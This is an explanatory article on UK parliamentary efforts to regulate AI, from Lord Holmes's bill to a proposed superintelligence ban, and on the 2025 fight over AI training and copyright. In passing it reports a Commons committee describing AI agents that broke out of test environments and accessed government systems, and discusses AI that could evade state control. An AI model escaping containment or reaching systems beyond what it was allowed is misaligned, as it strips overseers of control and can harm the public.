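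Lord Ranger doubted that any single body could do everything on the authority's list and thought health warnings would do nothing to build trust in AI.

Baroness Moyo, an economist, backed the bill but feared the authority would come to treat innovation as secondary. This is a reasonable worry about any regulator, since people blame regulators for accidents but rarely notice the products they discourage. She cited an estimate that AI could add more than $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. That figure is for AI as a whole and doesn't show what the bill would have cost. The bill also required the authority to consider whether each burden helped Britain's international competitiveness.

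Baroness Kidron asked ministers to put the bill's contents into a data bill if they would not support it. She quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society. The institute had called the government's approach "all eyes, no hands" because ministers were watching for risks without the powers to prevent them. Lord Holmes preferred a Yorkshire saying: "see all, hear all, do nowt". The authority proposed in his bill was open to some of the same criticism, because it would mostly have monitored, advised and coordinated, and would have relied on other regulators to act.

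Viscount Camrose, for the government, argued that regulators could already apply the White Paper's principles, and said the government was giving them £10 million to prepare. He warned that a law passed too soon might be ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date. He thought it premature to require AI officers even for the most capable systems, and said nobody had yet shown that labelling worked at scale. He expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles later. Like Donelan, he accepted that a law on the most capable models would eventually be necessary.

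Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, called the government's position incoherent. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had described AI as an existential threat but wanted no new regulator.

Camrose's argument for waiting was stronger for advanced models than for everyday uses. Lawmakers in early 2024 could easily have written rules for chatbots that did not suit the AI agents of two years later. But nobody needed to predict the technology to work out which regulator was responsible for what. Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative, had searched the White Paper for a list of regulators and what they regulate, but found none. He could name a government department and three other bodies that oversee education, but he could not tell which of them was checking the use of AI to mark exam papers. He said the search for regulatory gaps should go ahead even if the rest of the bill did not.

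### Two bills and two lapsed sessions

The Lords passed the bill on 10 May 2024. Lord Holmes warned that, without a British law, companies looking for certainty would align with the European Union's AI Act. Camrose said again that the government did not support the bill, according to Hansard. The bill went to the Commons, but the general election ended the session before MPs debated it.

Lord Holmes introduced the bill again on 4 March 2025. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists only a first reading, a formality without a debate, and the bill lapsed when the session ended in 2026. On 4 June 2026 he opened a short debate on the case for a cross-sector AI bill. In his opening speech he urged ministers to legislate and did not mention a third version of his own bill.

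In September 2024 Lord Clement-Jones introduced a narrower private member's bill, which would have required public bodies to assess the likely effects of systems used for automated decisions and to meet standards of transparency. It might have helped a benefit claimant, but it would not have covered a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software. It did not become law either.

### Labour's promise

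In opposition, Labour had promised to regulate AI quickly. Baroness Twycross, speaking for the party in March 2024, said that a Labour government "would act decisively and not delay" and would require safety reports from companies developing the most advanced AI. In May Lord Leong told peers that Labour would "urgently introduce binding regulation". In January 2026, as a minister, he turned down Lord Fairfax's requests for action on superintelligence.

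Labour welcomed the principles of Lord Holmes's bill but never promised to enact it. Its manifesto commitment to regulate AI covered only the companies developing the most powerful models, which his bill had left out. By June 2026 Labour had neither enacted the bill nor legislated on its own commitment, though it had set up the Regulatory Innovation Office it had also promised.

Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, reminded his own government in that month's debate that it had repeated the commitment in the 2024 King's Speech, and asked why ministers had dropped it. Baroness Lloyd did not explain in her speech, so Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked again. She replied that AI has many uses and that regulators understand their own sectors, according to Hansard (2026).

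This is a reasonable answer to Lord Holmes, who wanted one framework for every sector, but it does not address Lord Watson's point, because a company training a general-purpose model is not yet working in any sector.

Baroness Lloyd pointed to letters ministers had sent in January asking 19 regulators how they would enable safe innovation with AI. She also mentioned a planned regulating for growth bill, which would allow sandboxes across the economy. This plan resembles Lord Holmes's third clause. Lord Clement-Jones was suspicious of the plan because the government's notes suggested that a successful trial could lead ministers to disapply a law permanently.

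Peers disagreed about what to do next. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, said companies had a commercial reason to take safety seriously, as Anthropic had shown by voluntarily giving its Mythos model to the AI Security Institute for evaluation. Lord Tarassenko said the institute was the only government body outside America with access to Mythos for safety testing, but that it was just a unit within a department and a future government could close it overnight. He had proposed a private member's bill to make the institute independent by law, but the bill did not come up in the ballot.

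Andy Burnham had become prime minister by July. According to UK Parliament, ministers still preferred "context-specific regulation" and said they would legislate where they needed to. On 30 November Burnham warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which it could improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and keeping AI away from bad actors. He planned to pursue this through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, but did not announce a general AI law.

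Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a general AI law outright on 6 December. He said a legal duty to test models before release would be counter-productive, and that Britain might lose access to the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

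The case for waiting has changed a good deal since 2024. Camrose said ministers did not understand the risks well enough to legislate. Burnham's government thinks the danger is close, but Reynolds fears how the companies would respond to a law.

That fear is plausible, because the institute sees new models only with the companies' consent. But a system that depends on consent is weakest when a company has something to hide. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Lord Black of Brentwood, deputy chairman of the Telegraph's parent company, had offered some evidence for that view in June. Google had just promised publishers more control over the use of their work, after new requirements from Britain's competition regulator, and had not left the country. However, Google had a large search business in Britain to protect, and a company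 would lose much less by delaying the British release of a new model.

Ministers may be seeking some of these powers through another bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If the clause does what Smith described, it would give the government powers over developers that Lord Holmes's proposed authority would not have.

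### The House of Commons

MPs were calling for AI legislation at least as early as Lord Holmes was. In March 2024, Lord Clement-Jones said he ultimately wanted the approach in the Commons science committee's 2023 interim report on AI governance. By his account, the committee recommended risk-based rules for all sectors, with specific rules for some, such as finance. These would apply to companies developing AI and those adopting it.

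MPs have also debated the loss of human control. Westminster Brief reported that in a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, one MP feared that Parliament might never get AI back under control if it did not regulate at the right time. In May 2026 another MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough when scientists were comparing AI to nuclear and biological threats. The minister gave much the same answer that peers had received, that AI is regulated at the point of use, and added that ministers had new powers over chatbots.

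The most detailed proposals came from the Commons committee that Byrne chairs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The committee described agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. It identified ten gaps:

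1. No definition of acceptable harms or risks.
2. No legal power to obtain access to models.
3. No independent verification of companies' safety claims.
4. Too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies.
5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release.
6. No compulsory reporting of incidents.
7. No power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
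9. Inadequate liability and redress.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

Lord Holmes's bill would have left most of these open. His accredited auditors would have helped with the third, and perhaps with the second. The bill named redress as a principle without setting out how people would get it, and it had no provisions on incidents, whistleblowers or the power to halt a model. The committee had three more years of evidence, and its list is a better guide to what a law on dangerous AI would need.

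Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went much further. He first proposed an amendment that would have let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. On 8 September 2026 he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in The House, he argued that a superintelligent system would endanger the country that built it, and that no country could wield it as a weapon.

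ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI that could seriously harm national security because it can overpower or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such an AI could be imprisoned for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

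The draft would also restrict work that might lead to superintelligence. Ministers would monitor large suppliers of computing power. Developers would have to take precautions against making their models materially better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology. It would be a crime to work on AI that does a substantial part of AI research without a person approving each important stage.

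This would affect ordinary AI companies long before any of them came close to building superintelligence. For example, a model that gets better at finding faults in software will often get better at hacking too. The ban on automated research is more precisely targeted because it covers the development that Burnham described two months later as a tipping point.

A British ban would not cover most of the leading developers, which are in the United States and China. Sobel's bill would therefore also require the government to seek an international prohibition, though he accepted that it might not achieve one on its own. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), the government declined to back the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security.

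## Baroness Kidron's 2025 amendments on AI and copyright

Viscount Camrose told peers in July 2023 that copying protected works to train an AI infringes copyright unless a licence or legal exception permits it. Two years later a Labour minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, told the Lords much the same, according to Parallel Parliament, which republishes Hansard. She added that the law was complex and disputed. By then the main argument was about how authors and musicians could enforce their rights when they could not see who had copied their work.

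### How training copies creative work

A company building a large model needs billions of pages, pictures or recordings. It often collects them with web crawlers, programs that visit websites and download what they find. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how developers also use ready-made collections, one of which included a set of pirated books.

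The company copies this material onto its own computers and uses it to adjust the model. The finished model does not store each work as a database would, so a novelist cannot search it for her book. She might get it to repeat a passage, but failing to do so would not prove that the company never copied the book, and UK law does not require the company to tell her whether it did.

Even if she found out, UK copyright law might not apply. The applicable law depends on where the copying happens, and the large developers told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States. There they argue that "fair use", a flexible American exception to copyright, covers training. More than 70 American copyright cases involving AI had reportedly begun by March 2026.

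In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on changing copyright law. It preferred a new exception that would let companies copy any work they could lawfully access, unless the owner had opted out in a machine-readable form. In return, companies would have had to be more open about their training data. Creators replied that they could not opt out every copy of their work on other people's websites. Several developers objected that if opting out was easy, so many owners would do it that the exception would be useless.

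Before the 2025 amendments, the Lords report on large language models had urged ministers to settle the copyright dispute, and Lord Holmes's bill would have required records of training data. Baroness Kidron, a film-maker, had proposed a copyright amendment to a different bill in January 2024. Baroness Jones, then in opposition, hoped that bill would "deliver that long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*. In 2025, as a minister, she had to resist Baroness Kidron's amendments.

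### From fines to a draft bill

The Data (Use and Access) Bill dealt with matters such as digital identity checks and a register of underground pipes and cables. Ministers had not meant it to cover AI and copyright. In January 2025 peers voted by 145 to 126 to add Baroness Kidron's clauses, which would have made the operators of crawlers and general-purpose models comply with UK copyright law wherever they did their training, and disclose which works they had used. The Commons removed the clauses. The government instead promised an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI, both within 12 months of the bill becoming law.

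Both Houses must agree on the text of a bill before it can become law. If they disagree, they send the bill back and forth in a process members call ping-pong. Each House can accept the other's changes, reject them or suggest something else.

On 12 May peers backed a new version of the amendment by 272 votes to 125, as Complete Music Update (2025) reported. The text in the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* gave ministers 12 months to put draft regulations before Parliament. Any company whose AI service had a significant number of British users would have had to publish information about its training data and let copyright owners identify every work of theirs that it had used. It would also have had to name its crawlers and explain what each was for. Ministers could have made lighter rules for small companies, but would have had to provide for enforcement, including financial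 penalties.

MPs' only formal reason for rejecting this amendment was that it would involve "charges on public funds". This was a claim of financial privilege, the Commons' sole right to decide on taxes and public spending. By convention, the Lords does not insist on an amendment after such a claim, but it can propose a different one.

Peers passed Baroness Kidron's new amendment on 19 May by 287 votes to 118, according to BCLP's *AI and copyright*. Under the amendment, ministers still "must" make regulations giving copyright owners clear and accurate information about which of their works a company had used and how it had obtained them. This was stronger than her later description of it as a power for ministers to make regulations "in their own image". Only enforcement became optional, as something ministers "may" include. Ministers also had longer to act, because the deadline was now six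 months after their own report, which could have meant 18 months after the bill became law.

The Commons claimed financial privilege again. Before MPs voted on 22 May, the chair told them that the House would waive its privilege if they agreed to the amendment, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). MPs could therefore have accepted the amendment, but claiming privilege let them reject it without giving a formal reason about copyright.

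On 2 June peers voted by 242 to 116 for a much weaker amendment. Within three months of its report, the government would have had to make a statement to the Commons on the extent of copyright infringement and the harm it did, and publish a draft bill on transparency, with provisions for enforcement, on the same day as the statement. Parliament would then have examined the draft, but the amendment did not oblige ministers to turn it into law.

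This time MPs' reasons addressed the proposal itself. They said the planned report made the statement unnecessary, and that requiring draft legislation within three months was not appropriate.

### Property rights and piecemeal law

Baroness Kidron argued that creators were asking the state to help them protect property they already owned. She said that the creative industries were worth £126 billion and were made up largely of freelancers, whose royalties had to cover sick leave, pensions and maternity leave. She told peers that "inaction is not neutral". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had acknowledged that AI models had already absorbed much creative work, so every month of delay suited the AI companies.

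Ministers asked what use transparency would be if a company refused to comply. Lord Freyberg, a crossbencher, replied that some companies would comply, and that they were losing out to competitors that took work without paying.

Baroness Kidron's repeated use of the word "stealing" went further than the evidence. Copying a British novel in California may be lawful there, and American courts had not settled the question. A list of training data would show that a company had copied the novel, but not whether it had broken the law. Even so, the list would help an author decide whether to sue or ask for a licence without having to guess whether her work had been copied.

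Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection and telecoms, set out the government's case on 3 June. According to Westminster Brief, he said that the music industry would need different transparency rules from publishing, and that Parliament also had to decide whether copyright should protect material made by AI. He wanted to deal with these issues together, after reading about 11,500 responses to the consultation. He knew of no earlier bill that had required a future one and specified its contents. He also asked who would decide whether the draft bill was good enough, and thought it might slow down the real one.

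These were reasonable objections to the June amendment, but less convincing as reasons for rejecting the earlier ones. Bryant said that transparency without enforcement would not make "the blindest bit of difference", but the 12 May amendment had included enforcement. The 19 May amendment would have let ministers finish their report before writing any rules.

MPs also reminded Bryant that in 2010 Parliament had given ministers a reserve power against music piracy, which they could use if the problem got worse. He doubted that regulations were the right way to do this, because MPs can accept or reject them but cannot amend them. Eight days later a peer asked why the government would not take a power it would not have to use. According to Westminster Brief, Baroness Jones answered that the government's existing powers were sufficient to make the regulations. She did not say which powers, and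 her answer is hard to reconcile with Bryant's.

Ministers' other main argument was that the elected House had to prevail. Bryant said that both main parties had supported the bill before the election and neither had promised to put copyright in it. By convention, the Lords does not block bills that a government promised in its manifesto, but Lord Clement-Jones denied that this bill was a manifesto commitment.

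Some peers suspected the real reason was American pressure. Lord Russell of Liverpool quoted a warning from JD Vance, the US vice-president, against foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Baroness Jones said the trade deal with the United States included no side deals, but she did not answer Lord Pannick's wider question about how much weight ministers had given to American concerns.

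Lord Vaizey thought both sides were exaggerating. According to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), he did not believe that the creative industries would collapse without the amendment or that it would bring British AI to a halt.

### The threat to the whole bill

Each time the Commons rejected its amendment in May, the Lords dropped it and proposed another. On 4 June Baroness Kidron asked peers to insist on the draft bill amendment instead. If one House insists on an amendment and the other insists on rejecting it without offering an alternative, the whole bill fails. Ministers could not have used the Parliament Acts to save this bill, because the Acts do not apply to bills that start in the Lords.

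Baroness Jones warned that peers were putting many other measures in the bill at risk, including help for coroners to obtain online data after a child's death and new offences for intimate deepfakes. Baroness Kidron, who had campaigned for the coroners' measures herself, replied that only the Commons could make the bill fail at that stage. MPs could still accept her amendment or suggest a compromise, and she promised not to press the matter again whatever they chose.

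The promise made the vote much safer, but it also meant ministers knew they only had to get through one more round. Lord Knight voted with the government on this issue for the first time because he feared losing the bill, though he still thought ministers had handled the matter "appallingly". Lord Rooker, a former Labour minister, stayed with Baroness Kidron because he wanted to force the Commons to make a real choice. Viscount Camrose, by now in opposition, called the government's conduct "reprehensible" but said his party would eventually respect the will of the elected House. Peers voted by 221 to 116 to insist.

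The Commons refused again and sent back the concessions that Baroness Jones had offered before the vote. If peers had insisted a second time, they could have brought down the bill. On 11 June Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, proposed a new amendment instead. It would have required anyone training an AI for British users to publish a list of the unlicensed copyright works they used. Copyright owners would have enforced this in the courts, so he thought it would avoid another claim of financial privilege. He withdrew it without a vote, saying that "enough probably is enough".

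The bill became law on 19 June. It placed no new duties on AI companies, but required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months, and a progress statement within six months if they had not finished. The report had to cover enforcement and AI developed abroad. Ministers had already promised the assessment and the report before the May votes. The later rounds brought the deadline forward by three months and added the two topics and the progress statement.

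### The 2026 report and its aftermath

The government issued its progress statement on 15 December 2025, according to DLA Piper (2026). It published the report and the impact assessment on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed.

Only 3 per cent of respondents to the consultation had supported the opt-out exception, while 81 per cent wanted companies to need a licence in all cases and 10 per cent wanted to leave the law unchanged. Many people had sent template answers written by campaign groups, so these figures are a poor guide to public opinion. But several of the AI developers the exception was supposed to help had not been won over either.

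The government said that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option, but it did not choose another. It said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that a reform would work, and that it would gather more evidence, including on a narrower exception for purposes such as scientific research. Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, wrote that the government had "essentially binned all of its options".

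More than 90 per cent of those who answered the question wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training material. Ministers agreed that disclosure would help creators, but proposed to develop best practice with the industry instead of imposing a legal duty. Developers had told them that listing every work would be expensive and sometimes impossible. One web page may contain several works with different owners, and many works carry no reliable information about their owners. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, feared that the cost would drive new firms out of the market.

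Some respondents had suggested a compromise in which companies would publish a list of the datasets they used and give details of individual works only to owners who asked. This would reduce the burden on companies considerably, though they would still need good records to answer requests. The European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, and California introduced a similar rule in January 2026. British creators can read these summaries, but neither law requires a list of individual works.

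The courts have not settled the issue either. In November 2025 the High Court ruled on the picture agency Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. It held that importing a model trained abroad could in principle infringe UK copyright, but only if the model contained copies of protected works. It found no evidence that Stability AI's model did. Getty went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

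Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose training data and gathered more than 10,000 signatures. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice as part of a review. In a letter dated 13 October, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), the MP Dame Caroline Dinenage asked when that review would appear. She also asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, because a reorganisation of departments had left it unclear.

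The basic position has not changed since Viscount Camrose described it in 2023. A company that copies protected works in Britain needs a licence or an exception, but it does not have to tell the owners what it has copied.

### Training data and AI safety

The peers who supported Baroness Kidron talked mostly about income, property and the power of a few American companies. On 4 June Lord Baker of Dorking quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's fear of creating a competitor to human beings, but applied it to artists losing control of their royalties, which was not the danger Bengio meant.

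Better information about training data would still have some value for safety. It could help outsiders find the causes of a model's biases, or discover that a company had trained the model on the questions in a safety test. It could also reveal that the training data included research on dangerous viruses, which would give testers a reason to examine the model's knowledge of biological weapons closely.

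Safety researchers would still have to test a model after its training sources were disclosed, because a list of sources does not show how well the model can combine what it has learned, or whether an AI agent will exceed its instructions. Baroness Kidron's amendments were also designed for copyright owners, not safety researchers. Lord Berkeley's version would have been even less useful for safety research, because a company that had licensed an entire library of virus research would not have had to disclose any of it.

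Anthropic argued for the other side on safety grounds, telling the consultation that a broad exception with no opt-out would "improve AI safety, reduce bias" and support competition. Some safety tools do need access to a wide range of material. Software that detects harmful content online, for example, has to analyse that content. This need supports an exception for such tools, and the government was still considering one, but it does not justify letting a company train a commercial song generator on other people's songs.

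The dispute is more relevant to AI safety where it concerns foreign developers. The amendment of 12 May would have given ministers legal power over any AI company with enough British users, wherever it had trained its models, and a law on dangerous AI would need a similar reach. In its March report the government feared that companies might withhold or delay new models if Britain applied its copyright law to training abroad. In December Jonathan Reynolds made a similar argument against compulsory safety tests. The leading American developers have continued to sell their models in the European Union under its disclosure rules. This suggests that they will accept some conditions for access to a large market, but the EU requires only a summary and has far more customers than Britain.
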